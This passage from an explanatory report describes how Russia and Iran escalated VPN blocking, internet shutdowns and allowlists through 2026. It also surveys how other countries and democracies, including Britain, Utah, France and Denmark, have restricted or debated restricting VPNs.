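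The next law extended penalties to individuals. Meduza (2025) reported that the new provisions were added as amendments to a bill on penalties in transport and logistics. Putin signed it at the end of July 2025, and from 1 September anyone who "deliberately" searched for "extremist" material faced a fine of 3,000 to 5,000 roubles ($37 to $62). Individuals could be fined 80,000 roubles for advertising a VPN, and companies 500,000. A separate law made using a VPN an aggravating circumstance in a crime.

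The digital development minister, Maksut Shadayev, said ordinary people had nothing to fear. According to TASS, the state news agency, he said search engines would hand over queries only in criminal cases and police would have to prove the user knew the material was on the official extremist list. Some government loyalists were not reassured. OVD-Info (2025), a group that monitors political prosecutions, quotes Yekaterina Mizulina, who runs a pro-government organisation that reports harmful content, calling the law "the first attempt at state-level tracking" of Russians' "digital footprint". She worried partly because her own staff search for such material so they can report it.

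Levin's promise of 2017 had not quite been broken. Using a VPN was still legal, although it could now lengthen a sentence.

### From named services to address ranges

Roskomnadzor's campaign against the VPNs themselves sped up over the same period. It had blocked 197 services by October 2024. *Пропустили блоковой* (2026), in the business daily Kommersant, puts the total at 258 by October 2025 and 439 by January 2026, and Human Rights Watch (2026) puts it at 469 by February 2026. These totals measure the regulator's activity better than its success, since a blocked service can move to new servers and a new one can open under another name.

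Roskomnadzor also used TSPU to block whole VPN protocols, regardless of which service used them. ACF dates mass disruption of OpenVPN to May 2023 and of WireGuard, another common protocol, to that August. Two years later, a volunteer monitoring project found at least seven protocols blocked, although results varied by region, by provider, and between landline and mobile connections.

In December 2025 Roskomnadzor stepped up its blocking of three more protocols, SOCKS5, L2TP and VLESS. VLESS mattered most because people use it to disguise VPN traffic as an ordinary encrypted visit to a website, which makes the traffic much harder for the filter to recognise. According to Mediazona, reports that Roskomnadzor had blocked VLESS were oversimplified. Most VPN companies sent their customers new settings and kept operating.

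Disguised traffic still reveals its destination, and few ordinary Russians have reason to exchange a lot of data with a rented server in a German data centre. In June 2025 users reported a block that exploited this. Connections to foreign data centres opened normally, then froze after the server had sent about 15 to 20 kilobytes, even when the traffic looked like normal web browsing. *VPN подключается, соединение с серверами устанавливается, но ничего не загружается* (2026), on the Russian technology site iXBT, describes similar results that a developer project called Red Atlas measured on 28 November 2026. In one part of the mobile network of MTS, a large operator, 65 of 689 foreign addresses failed in this way, including every tested server at five big hosting companies. In a control test, a 256-kilobyte file stopped loading after exactly 16,384 bytes, but it loaded almost at once through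 Frankfurt.

Standard checks show such a server as available, and a VPN app may show a connection while no data arrives. The project did not find this problem on two other mobile networks, and it has no proof that TSPU caused the problem on MTS.

### Apps that report on their users

The state then asked private companies to find VPN users for it. At the end of March 2026 Shadayev met more than twenty of the largest Russian internet companies, including Yandex, the state-controlled bank Sberbank and the big online marketplaces. He gave them until 15 April to refuse service to anyone using a VPN. Companies that did not comply could lose their place on the allowlist of sites that keep working during mobile shutdowns, as well as an accreditation that brings tax breaks and lets their staff defer military service.

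The ministry sent out a manual for detecting VPNs. Under it, a company first compares the customer's IP address with lists of Russian and blocked addresses. Its phone app then looks for signs of a VPN on the device, for instance by sending requests to a Russian site and a foreign one at the same time and comparing the answers. If the requests appear to come from different countries, the phone is probably sending only its foreign traffic through a VPN. Checks on computers come at a later stage.

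The manual acknowledges that none of these checks is fully reliable. Коммерсантъ's *Сбои без правил* quotes its warning that corporate VPNs, antivirus programs and networks in which many devices share an address can cause false alarms. For suspected corporate VPNs, the manual suggests checking whether the person connects during working hours and, in doubtful cases, comparing the phone's satellite location with that of the mobile mast it is using. Mediazona notes that the checks are easy to get around, since apps on iPhones cannot readily detect whether a VPN is on and Android lets users exempt chosen apps from the VPN.

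The order looked like a weak way to make people switch off their VPNs, but the information it produced may have been more valuable to the state. Researchers at RKS Global, an internet freedom group, examined 30 Android apps from Russian companies by mid-April and found VPN detection in all of them. At least 19 also had tools for sending the results somewhere, according to *Серверы живут один-два дня*, an article on the regional news site Подмосковье сегодня that relays an investigation by the VPN company Amnezia. A VPN server's address is hard to find from the network if the traffic is well disguised, but a shopping app on the phone of someone who has left the VPN on can record the address the customer appears to come from.

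Shadayev also asked mobile operators to charge extra for more than 15 gigabytes of foreign traffic a month. He was aiming at VPN users, whose traffic all goes abroad first, but the charge would also apply to anyone downloading large files from a foreign site. In early November, AppleInsider.ru's *В России началась новая волна блокировок VPN* described a limit on foreign traffic as a possible next step, which suggests the charge was still only a proposal.

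### The attack on Amnezia and the autumn of 2026

In June 2026 a developer of Amnezia, one of the most popular VPNs in Russia, said the authorities had blocked its IP addresses in bulk, sent its employees phishing emails to get at sensitive data and flooded its servers with junk traffic. Human Rights Watch treats this as a coordinated state operation. Bulk blocking by TSPU is visibly the state's work, but outsiders can't easily confirm who sent the emails or the junk traffic. The company took a month and a half to fully restore its service. It told TechRadar (*Ryssland trappar upp blockeringen av VPN-tjänster efter valet till statsduman*) that it had rebuilt its servers and strengthened its protocol, and that the next wave of blocking, in September, had not affected it.

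Other services fared worse, with 20 VPN providers reporting disruption at the beginning of August. A representative of one told Human Rights Watch that the authorities had started blocking large groups of IP addresses at once, including entire ranges that a hosting company had assigned to a VPN service. Replacing a whole range takes longer and costs more than replacing a server. Wider blocks are also more likely to cut off unrelated services.

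Ten VPN services reported tighter restrictions within a week of the Duma elections in September, according to Meduza's *Russia steps up VPN blocking after parliamentary elections* (2026). One had to replace eight servers in five days, and two others said that Roskomnadzor had blocked all of theirs. Alexey Kozlyuk, chairman of an industry association called the VPN Guild, saw this as a continuation of the pressure that began in August, though the timing could suggest a political motive. Some services noticed no change.

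In early November the blocks reached private servers that only two or three people used. Until then, the standard advice for avoiding blocks had been to run a small private server, because so few people connected to it.

The most detailed account of that month comes from about 1.3 million messages that administrators of such servers wrote over 15 months. An analyst collected the messages and published the results on 2 December. *Одна минута на 19 IP-адресов* (Antipov, 2026) summarises them for the security news site SecurityLab. One administrator lost 19 IP addresses in a single minute on 5 November, and another lost three quarters of his servers. In some cases a new address stopped working after about three minutes. Many servers came back on 7 November, but the restrictions returned a day later. By 14 November, administrators reported that addresses on MTS and a related Moscow network lasted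 one or two minutes. One specialist's first server had run for more than a year, his next two for about 40 days each and the last for four days.

In 2021, when ACF was trying to keep its election app working, Roskomnadzor already needed only minutes to find and suppress many of its new addresses. But the app was public, so the regulator could study it. Finding a private server that quickly, with hardly any traffic to go on, would be much harder.

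The study can't establish how widespread such speed was. It covers one professional community, whose members write when something breaks. The analyst sorted the messages with search patterns and a language model and guessed that the totals might be off by 10 to 20%, but he didn't test the method's accuracy. He also made no network measurements. Complaints can rise for reasons other than blocking. They were most concentrated on 15 August, apparently because a cooling system failed in a foreign data centre. Red Atlas' measurements on MTS agree with some of the administrators' reports, but they cover few networks and don't measure how quickly new servers become unreachable.

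No one outside Roskomnadzor knows how it found the private servers. Amnezia says it used addresses that Russian apps collected. Others point to a machine-learning filtering system that Roskomnadzor's contractors finished developing in November. Antipov notes that no direct evidence links the new system to the faster blocks, and both explanations could be true.

### Stated purposes and later uses

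Parliament widened the registry beyond its original purpose by passing amendments, which people could read and object to, even if they could not stop them. The TSPU system also outgrew its purpose, but Roskomnadzor did not need a new law, or even an entry in a public list, for each target. Once it controlled TSPU devices in nearly every provider's network, it could go from slowing Twitter to blocking a protocol or a range of addresses by changing their instructions.

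This also undermined the 2017 arrangement, under which a VPN that filtered its customers' traffic could, on paper, still operate. A device that blocks every OpenVPN connection, or everything at a foreign hosting company, cannot distinguish VPNs that comply from those that don't, or people reading banned news from people logging in to work. As a result, the authorities have had to discuss special exemptions for corporate users.

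The escalation came partly from a contest with VPN companies, which added new servers and found better ways to disguise their traffic. Any government determined to stop VPN use would face the same contest. Russia's determination came from its decision to block several of the most popular foreign platforms after it invaded Ukraine. The blocks gave millions of people a reason to install a VPN, and Russia was unwilling to let them use it.

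Russia's history can't show how much each of these causes mattered. A country with no war, or with courts that sometimes ruled for the provider, might have stopped at the registry. Russia's case is also no evidence of what happened to child-protection blocklists elsewhere in Europe. The Russian powers may not even have drifted from their original purpose. If the talk of foreign disconnection in 2019 was mainly a pretext, the law worked as officials intended from the start, and the lesson concerns governments that already want to censor. If officials meant what they said and the equipment's convenience tempted them later, the warning applies much more widely. The public evidence is consistent with either account.

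## What happens when a state lets through only approved sites?

By November 2026 Roskomnadzor could apparently cut off some new private servers within minutes, but it still had to find each one. An allowlist removes that work by blocking everything the state has not approved. Disguising traffic also helps much less, because what looks like an ordinary visit to a foreign website is still blocked unless the state has approved that site.

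With an allowlist, officials' main task becomes compiling the list of approved sites. Overlooking a site can cut off a pharmacy or stop a haulage firm from processing its paperwork, whereas an omission from a blocklist leaves a forbidden site open. Iran and Russia have both used allowlists mainly during wars and unrest, and Iran has gone much further.

### Iran's domestic network

Iran's National Information Network can keep banks, government systems and domestic apps running when the state cuts off the outside internet. New Lines Magazine's *Iran's Internet Blackout Was Decades in the Making* traces the idea to the early 2000s, when China's approach won supporters in Iran. In one early attempt, users who tried to open a blocked site saw a page suggesting approved alternatives. Anyone looking for the Iranian Journalists' Association got a link to a "Muslim Journalists' Association" that the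 state had recognised in its place.

Iran's authorities blocked Twitter and Facebook during the protests of 2009 and later set up a Supreme Council of Cyberspace. It pushed for domestic data centres, search engines, messaging apps and exchange points where Iranian networks could pass traffic to one another without sending it abroad. The aim was to have an Iranian version ready for every service the state blocked.

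The Iranian state also needed control of the country's international internet connections. *Iran's January 2026 Internet Shutdown* (Aceto, Persico and Pescapè, 2026) describes two international gateways. The state-owned Telecommunication Infrastructure Company carries most of the traffic, and a research institute mainly serves universities. Iran can do much of its filtering at a few points, whereas Russia had to install devices inside hundreds of providers' networks.

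Iran's authorities changed their method with each crisis. In November 2019 they mostly withdrew the country's routes, the public announcements that tell other networks where to send data for Iranian addresses. Most people lost access to the outside internet for about six days. In September 2022 they cut mobile networks at night, for roughly 100 hours over two weeks, and left fixed lines on to limit the economic damage. In June 2025, during a war with Israel, they left the routes in place and filtered traffic at the national gateway, using forged DNS answers, deep packet inspection and a list of permitted protocols. International traffic fell by about 90%, although circumvention tools kept millions of people partly connected.

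### January and February 2026

From 29 December 2025, as protests spread, people in Tehran and several provincial cities reported outages and severe slowdowns, often only in the protest areas. On 8 January the state cut off the whole country, and international traffic fell to almost nothing in a little over two hours. Yet about 98% of Iran's ordinary (IPv4) address space stayed in the world's routing tables, so anyone watching only the routes would have seen little wrong. Data sent to Iran still had a path to follow, but filters at the edge of the network dropped it on arrival.

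This first cut also took down the National Information Network, landlines and the special SIM cards that normally exempt their holders from filtering. Card terminals and cash machines stopped working. According to the Greek news site Enikos, *Wired* concluded that the domestic network could not operate independently in a total blackout. That may be too strong, because Aceto and colleagues say that the authorities disabled the domestic infrastructure themselves. If so, the terminals failed more because of a clumsy shutdown than because of a weakness in the network.

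Service began to return on 18 January, and more broadly around the 27th, but traffic stayed below its earlier level. In February the government approved a ten-year document on "electronic passive defence". In *The Digital Frontline*, Filterwatch, a digital rights group that monitors Iranian censorship, explains that the document requires the state to be able to disconnect the domestic network from foreign ones.

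The state used that ability within weeks. On 28 February the United States and Israel began air strikes on Iran, and traffic on the three main operators fell to nearly zero within hours. This time the National Information Network stayed up. News agencies quickly published a list of "essential websites", which included domestic search engines, maps, translation tools, app stores, government portals and four Iranian messaging apps. Newsrooms, some government systems and holders of approved SIM cards kept global access from the start.

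The two shutdowns looked much the same from abroad. *From War to Sovereignty* (2026), by IODA, an outage-monitoring project at the Georgia Institute of Technology, reports that responses to IODA's test signals fell to about 3% both times. The main difference was inside the country, where in March people could still use a bank app or message a relative. By late April the authorities had also let Google Search and Google Images into the domestic network, which suggests that the search engines on the official list were not good enough.

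Services on the approved list could still be hacked. Soon after the strikes began, attackers took over Bade Saba, a prayer-times app with more than 30 million installs, and used its notifications to urge soldiers to surrender.

### The return in May, and two measurements that disagree

The second cut lasted 88 days. On 12 May President Masoud Pezeshkian set up a committee on internet policy, which voted 9–2 on 25 May to restore access. Service began to return the next day. After four people complained, including a member of the Supreme Council of Cyberspace, a court ordered the government to suspend the committee's work, but the reconnection continued. The president's deputy published a poll in which only 8.2% of respondents wanted to keep the existing restrictions.

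Two monitoring companies then measured the recovery differently. NetBlocks put Iran's connectivity at about 86% of its earlier level, while Kentik put its traffic at about 40%, according to Associated Press' *Iranians are back online after a monthslong shutdown but face heavy restrictions* (2026). Connectivity measures whether devices can connect, and traffic measures how much data they exchange, so a phone that gets online but can barely load a page counts fully toward connectivity but adds little traffic.

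Filterwatch's *The Illusion of Reconnection* (2026) attributes the gap to deliberate interference. It cites measurements of artificial delays, unstable connections, DNS tampering and severe limits on UDP, the protocol that QUIC and many VPNs use. Filterwatch argues that the government reopened the gateways so that automated monitors would register a recovery, while keeping the volume of data low.

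The interference seems well supported, but the motive is Filterwatch's inference. Some of the gap would probably have appeared anyway, because some online businesses had closed and many free VPNs had gone offline during the shutdown, so people who had used them to watch YouTube had less to load. The traffic figure is also uncertain. Filterwatch quotes Kentik's estimate for 28 May as about 60%, and the Associated Press published its 40% on the same day. The lower number may have been measured earlier, while traffic was still rising.

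### Who gets through

Iran had begun giving some users more access than others before the war. Filterwatch (2025) reported that in autumn 2025 students at several large public universities found that YouTube worked without a VPN. Senior officials already had "white SIMs", which give their holders access to the global internet even when the public has none. During the 2026 shutdown the government extended these to some professions. New Lines Magazine lists lawyers, doctors, engineers, professors, journalists, influencers and online traders among those who could qualify. At one point, it seemed that any professional body could apply to the National Center for Cyberspace, the council's executive arm, for a level of access for its members.

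Internet Pro was a commercial version of this. Reports of it appeared on 25 February, three days before the strikes, and the government formally unveiled it on 14 April. At first only one operator offered it, to 500 customers. Buyers needed a business licence and an identity check, and paid 2,178,000 tomans for the SIM card. Data cost 8,000 tomans a gigabyte, or 40,000 for sites the state had blocked.

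By May the service was open to members of the Chamber of Commerce, start-ups, technology companies and retailers, who paid about $11 for their first 50 gigabytes (*DW's In Iran, internet access becomes a luxury for the few*, 2026). Based on the Associated Press' figures, that is roughly three times the price per gigabyte of ordinary mobile data after the shutdown. The plan also set a daily limit on foreign traffic.

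Even these customers did not get the whole internet, and many still needed a VPN for Instagram, X and YouTube. Raaznet's *Digital Censorship & Repression* describes several categories of Internet Pro, each opening different services, including YouTube for academics. For *The price of access*, Payande (2026) interviewed ten business owners, technicians and users inside Iran. They described Pro SIMs that opened only a narrow set of services. They also described a separate "white internet" for businesses, which worked in one location for a limited time and was often arranged through a chamber of commerce. Filterwatch had described the February version as unfiltered, so the terms either tightened or varied between operators.

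Every Internet Pro account is tied to a national ID number and a registered phone. One 19-year-old engineering student told DW she wasn't sure she would accept an account if offered one. She was still buying a VPN on the black market, where prices had soared. Students did not qualify for accounts, and neither did women who supported their families by selling food or clothes online.

People outside the exempt groups also got unfiltered access. MCI, one of the main mobile operators, provided it to selected groups through a scheme called the "Stable Communication Network". In early March, Telegram channels that sell VPNs began to circulate codes that customers could dial to buy the same access for about 40,000 tomans a gigabyte. MCI's codes stopped working after the leak, but Filterwatch's sources say the project continued with new ones. Traders sold white SIMs too. Filterwatch also found little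 checking of whether Internet Pro customers used the service for business, so in effect anyone with a licence and enough money could get it.

Officials argued about this in public. In June, according to the Iranian technology site Digiato, the first vice-president, Mohammad Reza Aref, said that a man who had opposed open access in meetings had an unrestricted line himself. The head of the state inspection organisation asked the judiciary to stop Internet Pro because of violations by the operators. It is unclear whether the judiciary acted, but the service had outlasted the shutdown it was supposed to relieve.

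### Why Iran can't rely on domestic substitutes as China does

Iran has its own versions of the big foreign platforms, including the video site Aparat and dozens of messaging apps, but it blocked most of the foreign ones only after people had come to depend on them. Free Press Journal's *Iran Calls Starlink A 'Tool Of War'* cites a deputy minister as saying that the state blocked Telegram after the protests of 2017–18 and WhatsApp and Instagram after those of 2022–23. By then small traders were reaching their customers through these services. When the internet returned in May 2026, businesses announced their reopening on Instagram and Telegram, which the state had blocked.

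Iran's market is also far smaller than China's, at about 90 million people, which presumably makes it harder for a domestic platform to pay for itself. Users of the national network complained to the Associated Press of poor service and heavy censorship. Mohammad Amin Aghamiri, who heads the national cyberspace centre, acknowledged in November that the network had not reached its target and lagged in some areas. But he said domestic banking, ride-hailing and messaging now work fully without the outside internet (*Report's Iran launches domestic satellite internet project to counter Starlink*, 2026).

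China can block a foreign platform and still leave most people with a substitute. When Iran cuts the foreign internet, it also cuts off many of its own businesses. One Chamber of Commerce member put the cost at $30–40 million a day, and about 10 million Iranians have jobs that depend on being connected, according to the communications minister. Pressure to make exceptions therefore starts almost immediately. In the first days of the February shutdown, a representative of online businesses asked for separate access for them.

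In November a deputy at Iran's cyberspace centre told the state broadcaster that filtering alone was not enough, and described a 32-step plan to strengthen Iranian platforms. He said foreign platforms that accept Iranian rules could get a licence, while those he called warlike would face restrictions.

### Russia's list of approved services

Russia applies its allowlist to mobile internet, and only in areas where a shutdown is in force. In 2025, the authorities repeatedly cut mobile data in response to the threat of Ukrainian drone attacks. As the cuts spread to more regions, people lost access to maps, taxis, messaging and bank apps, iXBT reports. The digital development ministry began a trial of the list in early September 2025 to keep the most important services working.

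The shutdowns are hard to count from outside because the rules for them are secret. *FSB Federacji Rosyjskiej potwierdziła istnienie rozporządzenia rządu dotyczącego odcięcia dostępu do internetu*, an article from the Ukrainian outlet UA.News, describes a lawsuit by 24 residents of the Volgograd region over regular cuts between September and December 2025. In its reply, the FSB, Russia's security service, cited an unpublished government decree of 11 September 2025. According to the residents' lawyer, the FSB also said it had agreed procedures with three operators, which must not disclose their cooperation or the measures they use. The court held its first hearing on 17 November 2026.

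Shutdowns also happen for reasons other than drones. Saint Petersburg had large-scale mobile internet outages during a visit by Putin, and the Kremlin said it had restricted service during the city's economic forum to prevent security threats (*UA.News' W Rosji zaczną odłączać niezarejestrowane smartfony od sieci komórkowej*). The same outlet reports that mobile internet in Buryatia, in eastern Siberia, will stay blocked until the war ends.

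The list had more than 500 entries in April 2026 and about 900 in November. It includes the state services portal, Yandex, the VK social network, the marketplaces Ozon and Avito, the national fast-payment system and large media outlets. The April additions included Ruwiki (a Russian alternative to Wikipedia), a volunteer search-and-rescue group, the Continental Hockey League and a channel run by the pro-Kremlin television host Vladimir Solovyov, according to the Saint Petersburg magazine Sobaka. All the services are Russian, and the ministry has required them to do all their computing inside the country. During a shutdown, phones therefore can't reach foreign sites, including those that host AI models.

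The ministry starts with the most popular Russian services, takes proposals from federal and regional authorities and clears each entry with the FSB, so a company can't simply register for a place on the list. The minister, Maksut Shadayev, says the FSB plays a decisive role. His main test has been the size of a service's daily audience. Kommersant quotes a software executive, Alexei Smirnov, who says that firms running electronic paperwork for road freight are helpless in a shutdown and don't know whom to approach. Igor Bederov, a security specialist, says that the authorities have turned down a great many companies, and that others have used their place on the list to compete. A place is valuable enough for the ministry to use it as leverage, as it did in spring 2026 when it told companies to refuse customers who use VPNs.

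In November Shadayev said the list had almost reached its technical limit, but he did not explain the limit in detail. According to Smirnov, the limit exists because every operator has to check every request from every subscriber in the affected area against the list, which takes a lot of processing. The ministry now plans to consider how much people need a service as well as how many use it, and Shadayev gave medical apps and maps of charging stations as examples.

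An allowlist also needs policing, even with only 900 sites on it, because the state approves a site without approving everything that someone may put on it. Meduza's *Russia’s Digital Development Ministry tries to crack down on banned sites* (2026) reports that in August the ministry began to act against allowlisted sites that carried banned material, including advertisements for VPNs. It contacted the site owners' hosting companies, content distribution networks and other suppliers of web protection.

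From April 2027, Russia will apply a similar rule to devices. A phone whose identification number is not in a state database will lose mobile service except for emergency calls and the state services portal.

### Access in December 2026

Most Iranians are back on a filtered version of the global internet and use VPNs to reach blocked sites. *This is how post-war internet in Iran looks* (Habibinia, 2026) reported in June that Instagram and TikTok were extremely hard to open even with a VPN. In October the mobile operators MCI and Irancell raised their prices by up to 40%, according to VOA's *Mobile internet tariffs in Iran rise by 40%*. On 1 December the opposition-leaning site Iran News Update was still describing access as more expensive and more restricted (*Novak, Iran's Internet*, 2026).

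Aghamiri said in November that restrictions would continue but did not amount to a shutdown. Mint's *US-Iran war* reported at the end of that month that the war that prompted the February cut had no final settlement. A new bill to limit access has been before lawmakers since September (RFE/RL's *Iran Moves To Tighten Grip On The Internet With New Bill*). Iran has gone back to a blocklist for daily use, with the domestic network and Internet Pro available for the next cut.

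In Russia, home connections are still filtered with blocklists, while phones are limited to the approved list when the authorities cut mobile data. Kommersant dates Moscow's most recent mobile restriction to late October. *«Белый список» не спас, домашний Wi-Fi тоже подводит* (Antipov, 2026) reports that on 23 November customers of all five operators in Moscow and Saint Petersburg complained of failures, which also affected home Wi-Fi and which the approved list did not prevent. Such complaints aren't enough to tell whether a failure was a deliberate shutdown or a fault.

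## Where else are VPNs restricted, and have democracies done it?

Governments elsewhere restrict VPNs without anything like Russia's TSPU or Iran's domestic network. Some block every VPN they can find. Others require registration, punish people who use a VPN for a forbidden purpose, or make VPN companies keep records on their customers. Authorities often enforce these laws more or less strictly than the wording suggests.

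### Bans, registers, penalties and records

Turkmenistan comes closest to a total block. A state company controls the country's international connections, so the government can filter everything in one place. In *Measuring and Evading Turkmenistan's Internet Censorship*, Nourin, Tran and colleagues (2023) tested 15.5 million domain names from outside the country and found more than 122,000 blocked. About 6,000 of the blocking rules were so broad that they also blocked 5.4 million unrelated names. In 2021 Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty reported that people applying for home internet had to swear on the Quran not to use a VPN, which suggests that the filter did not stop every VPN.

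Pakistan allows VPNs that users have registered with the telecom regulator. In late 2024 the interior ministry asked the regulator to block the rest, and users had until 30 November to register. The law ministry reportedly advised that the cybercrime law gave the regulator no power to do this, and the deadline passed without a general block. Pakistan may well have had the equipment for one, since it had bought a filtering system from the Chinese company Geedge. The regulator then turned to licensing VPN companies. For the time being, registration mattered mostly to businesses such as call centres and software exporters, which had reason to stay on good terms with the regulator.

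The United Arab Emirates punishes some uses of VPNs but does not ban them. Its cybercrime law prohibits using a false or borrowed IP address to commit or hide a crime. The penalty is imprisonment and a fine of 500,000 to 2 million dirhams (about $136,000 to $545,000). The telecom regulator said in 2016 that companies could use VPNs for their internal networks. The offence might cover using a VPN to make calls on a blocked app, but reports of prosecutions for that alone are rare.

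In Myanmar, enforcement has gone further than the law. The military government's cybersecurity law of January 2025 provides for up to six months in prison for setting up or offering a VPN service without permission, but omits an earlier draft's penalties for users. The army had already begun blocking VPNs in mid-2024, and Radio Free Asia reported that soldiers and police were also stopping people in the street, searching their phones for VPN apps and demanding money.

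In April 2022 the computer emergency response team of India, a democracy, ordered VPN companies to record each customer's name, contact details, IP addresses and reason for using the service, and to keep the records for at least five years. ExpressVPN, NordVPN and Surfshark removed their servers from India and went on serving Indian customers from abroad, so the order left the authorities with less access to those companies than before. At the start of 2025 Apple and Google removed several VPN apps from their Indian stores after a government demand. District magistrates in Jammu and Kashmir have banned VPN use for up to two months at a time, citing security.

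### Filters that democracies already run

The best-known narrow filter is British. The Internet Watch Foundation, a charity funded mainly by internet companies, keeps a list of web pages that show child sexual abuse. BT, the largest internet provider, began blocking the listed pages in 2004, and most other providers followed under pressure from ministers, although no statute required it.

BT's system, usually called Cleanfeed, works in two stages. It first checks whether a customer's traffic is going to an address that hosts a listed page. If so, the traffic passes through a second machine, which compares the exact page with the list. The system is cheap to run because only a small portion of traffic reaches the second stage, and it can block one page while leaving the rest of the site open.

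It has still caused collateral blocking. In December 2008 the foundation listed a Wikipedia article because it showed the cover of a 1976 rock album with a naked girl on it. Providers sent all their customers' Wikipedia traffic through the second machine, so huge numbers of British readers seemed to Wikipedia to share a few addresses. Wikipedia could no longer tell vandals from everyone else and stopped anonymous editing from those addresses. The foundation withdrew the listing within days. Encryption has since hidden the exact page a user requests, which has made the system much less precise.

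The foundation's list still covers only child sexual abuse material, but in 2011 the High Court ordered BT to use its Cleanfeed equipment to block a piracy site. The judge could do so partly because BT already had the equipment.

Australia tried to go further. In December 2007 a new Labor government announced a mandatory filter for every internet provider, and it later proposed to block everything that the national censors had refused to classify. That category includes child abuse material but also detailed instruction in crime. In March 2009 WikiLeaks published a list that it said was the regulator's existing blacklist. The regulator said the leaked list was not identical to its own, but the leaked list included a dentist's website, and opponents of secret blacklists kept citing that example.

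Australia's plan for a mandatory internet filter lost its chance of passing in 2010. Three large providers agreed to block child abuse sites voluntarily, which removed much of the case for forcing them to, and the opposition and the Greens both said they would vote against the bill. The government dropped the plan in November 2012. Instead, it used an old section of the Telecommunications Act, which obliges providers to help enforce the law, to have them block the worst child abuse sites on an Interpol list.

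Other agencies could use the same section. In 2013 the companies regulator asked providers to block an investment fraud site by IP address, and the block also cut off about 1,200 unrelated sites, including that of a community education group in Melbourne. The regulator later admitted that another of its requests had affected about 250,000 sites, most of them with little content. These blocks needed only a request from an agency, not the vote in parliament that the mandatory filter would have required.

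Germany passed a law in 2009 requiring internet providers to block child abuse sites on a police list. About 134,000 people signed a petition against it, and opponents argued that the authorities should get hosts to delete the material instead. The next government told the police not to use the law, and parliament repealed it in 2011.

### Britain's age checks and the VPN question

Age checks, more than these filters, led democratic governments to think about VPNs. On 25 July 2025 Britain's Online Safety Act began to require pornography sites and some other platforms to verify that users were adults. Spider's Web's *Kontrole wieku miały zwiększyć bezpieczeństwo dzieci. Skutek jest inny* (2026) reports research from the universities of Edinburgh, Newcastle and Durham, which estimated that VPN-related Google searches over the next eight weeks were 147% higher than earlier trends predicted.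 Many people who discussed VPNs on Reddit were adults who did not want to give identity documents or face scans to a verification company.

Searches show interest in VPNs but not how many people installed one. Ofcom, the regulator, has estimated that daily VPN use in Britain rose from 1.2 million people before the checks to 2.2 million afterwards. Phelps adds in *UK government says it is exploring credit card checks for VPN users* that Ofcom had no evidence yet that children were behind the increase.

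By the end of January 2026, the House of Lords had voted for an amendment to ban VPNs for minors, and the government had promised a three-month consultation that would cover VPNs. Such a ban would have required VPN companies to check the age of every British customer.

The UK government decided against restricting VPNs in July. According to Stan (2026), in *The UK drops its VPN restrictions plan*, the government's own research had found that children used VPNs for privacy rather than to dodge age checks. TechRadar's *Three years after the Online Safety Act* reports that 7% of children had used one to reach restricted material. In its response, the government promised not to "ban or age-gate VPNs" and told platforms to detect and prevent evasion by children.

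As of December 2026, the British rules apply to websites and platforms. VPN companies have no duty to check ages, and both adults and children may use their services. But the culture department told a Lords committee, in evidence published on 24 November, that it was exploring credit card verification with VPN providers while "not pursuing age restrictions". Phelps, who writes for Rebel News, a partisan Canadian outlet, points out that only adults can have credit cards, so adults would be the ones checked, and each VPN account would be tied to a name and a bank. The check would also keep children out, as an age restriction would. So far it is only under discussion.

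The question of restricting VPNs may well return in Britain when its ban on social media for under-16s starts in 2027. TechRadar cites a survey by the mobile operator EE in which 42% of 11- to 15-year-olds said they would try to get round the ban. If platforms tie their age checks to the account rather than the location, a VPN probably won't help these children, and the government would have less reason to act against VPNs.

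### Utah's rule for websites

Utah was the first American state to pass a law aimed at VPN use. The governor signed Senate Bill 73 in March 2026 after it passed the state senate 22–2 and the house 66–1, according to BGR's *The First US Law Against VPNs Could Change How You Use Them* (2026). The law treats anyone physically in Utah as visiting a website from Utah, even if a VPN makes them appear to be elsewhere. A pornography site therefore breaks the law if it fails to check the age of someone in Salt Lake City who is connected through Germany. The law also forbids such sites to "facilitate or encourage" VPN use. TechRadar's *Utah becomes the first US state to target VPNs* gives the penalty as up to $2,500 per violation. VPNs remain legal, and the law imposes no duties on the companies that sell them.

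A website can't tell where a visitor using a VPN is. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group quoted in Engadget's *Utah won't enforce VPN age-verification law until legal challenge resolves*, argued that a cautious site would have to either refuse every known VPN address or check the age of every visitor in the world. Either way, a law in one small state would affect people who had never been there. Russia's digital ministry ran into the same problem when it told companies to turn away VPN users.

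Aylo, the Canadian company that owns Pornhub, sued. Utah put off enforcement twice, and in September a federal judge, David Barlow, temporarily blocked the location rule. Biometric Update's *Utah separates adult site age checks from blocked VPN provision* reports that the court found the rule effectively required websites to locate users more precisely than is possible, and that Aylo would probably win its constitutional challenge. Utah began enforcing the ordinary age checks on 2 November, and the location rule remains suspended. Pornhub had already left the state in 2023.

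Michigan legislators proposed a much broader bill that would ban both using and promoting VPNs, according to TechRadar's *VPNs are next on my list* (2026), so it would bind users as well as companies. It had not passed when Utah enacted its law.

### France and Denmark

France has repeatedly discussed restricting VPNs but has not done so. In 2023, members of parliament explored a restriction as an amendment to an internet regulation bill, but it was not adopted. In January 2026, after the National Assembly first approved a ban on social media for under-15s, a radio interviewer asked the digital minister, Anne Le Hénanff, about teenagers using VPNs to evade it, and she said VPNs were "the next topic on my list". According to the Ministère de la Culture, ministers also asked officials to study how people evade child protection measures, particularly with VPNs, and to reconcile "freedom of use"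 with protecting minors.

In May, Philippe Latombe, a centrist member of parliament, asked the government to explain its VPN policy, because it encouraged civil servants to use VPNs for remote work while some ministry websites turned away members of the public who used them. In *Doctrine gouvernementale en matière de VPN*, Latombe (2026) argued that a ban only seems like a good idea and would create a major security risk.

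The social media law itself then failed. According to Next's *Bruxelles retoque le projet français d'interdiction des réseaux sociaux*, the European Commission objected in July that France could set a minimum age but could not add duties for platforms on its own, because EU law already covers them. On 14 August the Constitutional Council, which reviews laws before they take effect, struck down the ban. Journal du Net's *Le Conseil constitutionnel censure l'interdiction des réseaux sociaux* reports that the council accepted the aim of protecting children but objected that the ban treated every service and every child under 15 alike and gave parents no way to lift it. The law would also have made adults prove their age without adequately protecting their privacy.

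President Emmanuel Macron asked for a new text, which the government wants by spring 2027. According to TechRadar's *France blocks under-15 social media ban over freedom of expression fears*, the ruling also paused the review of VPNs. As of December 2026, France therefore has no VPN measure in force and no bill that would create one.

Denmark's proposed VPN restrictions concerned films and piracy, although the country often appears on lists of those that wanted to ban VPNs because of age checks. A draft bill from the culture ministry in late 2025 would have made it illegal to use a VPN to watch streaming services not available in Denmark or to reach blocked sites. Unlike the British and Utah texts, it applied directly to users. After a public outcry, the culture minister, Jakob Engel-Schmidt, withdrew the VPN clause in December 2025 and said he had never meant to outlaw VPNs.

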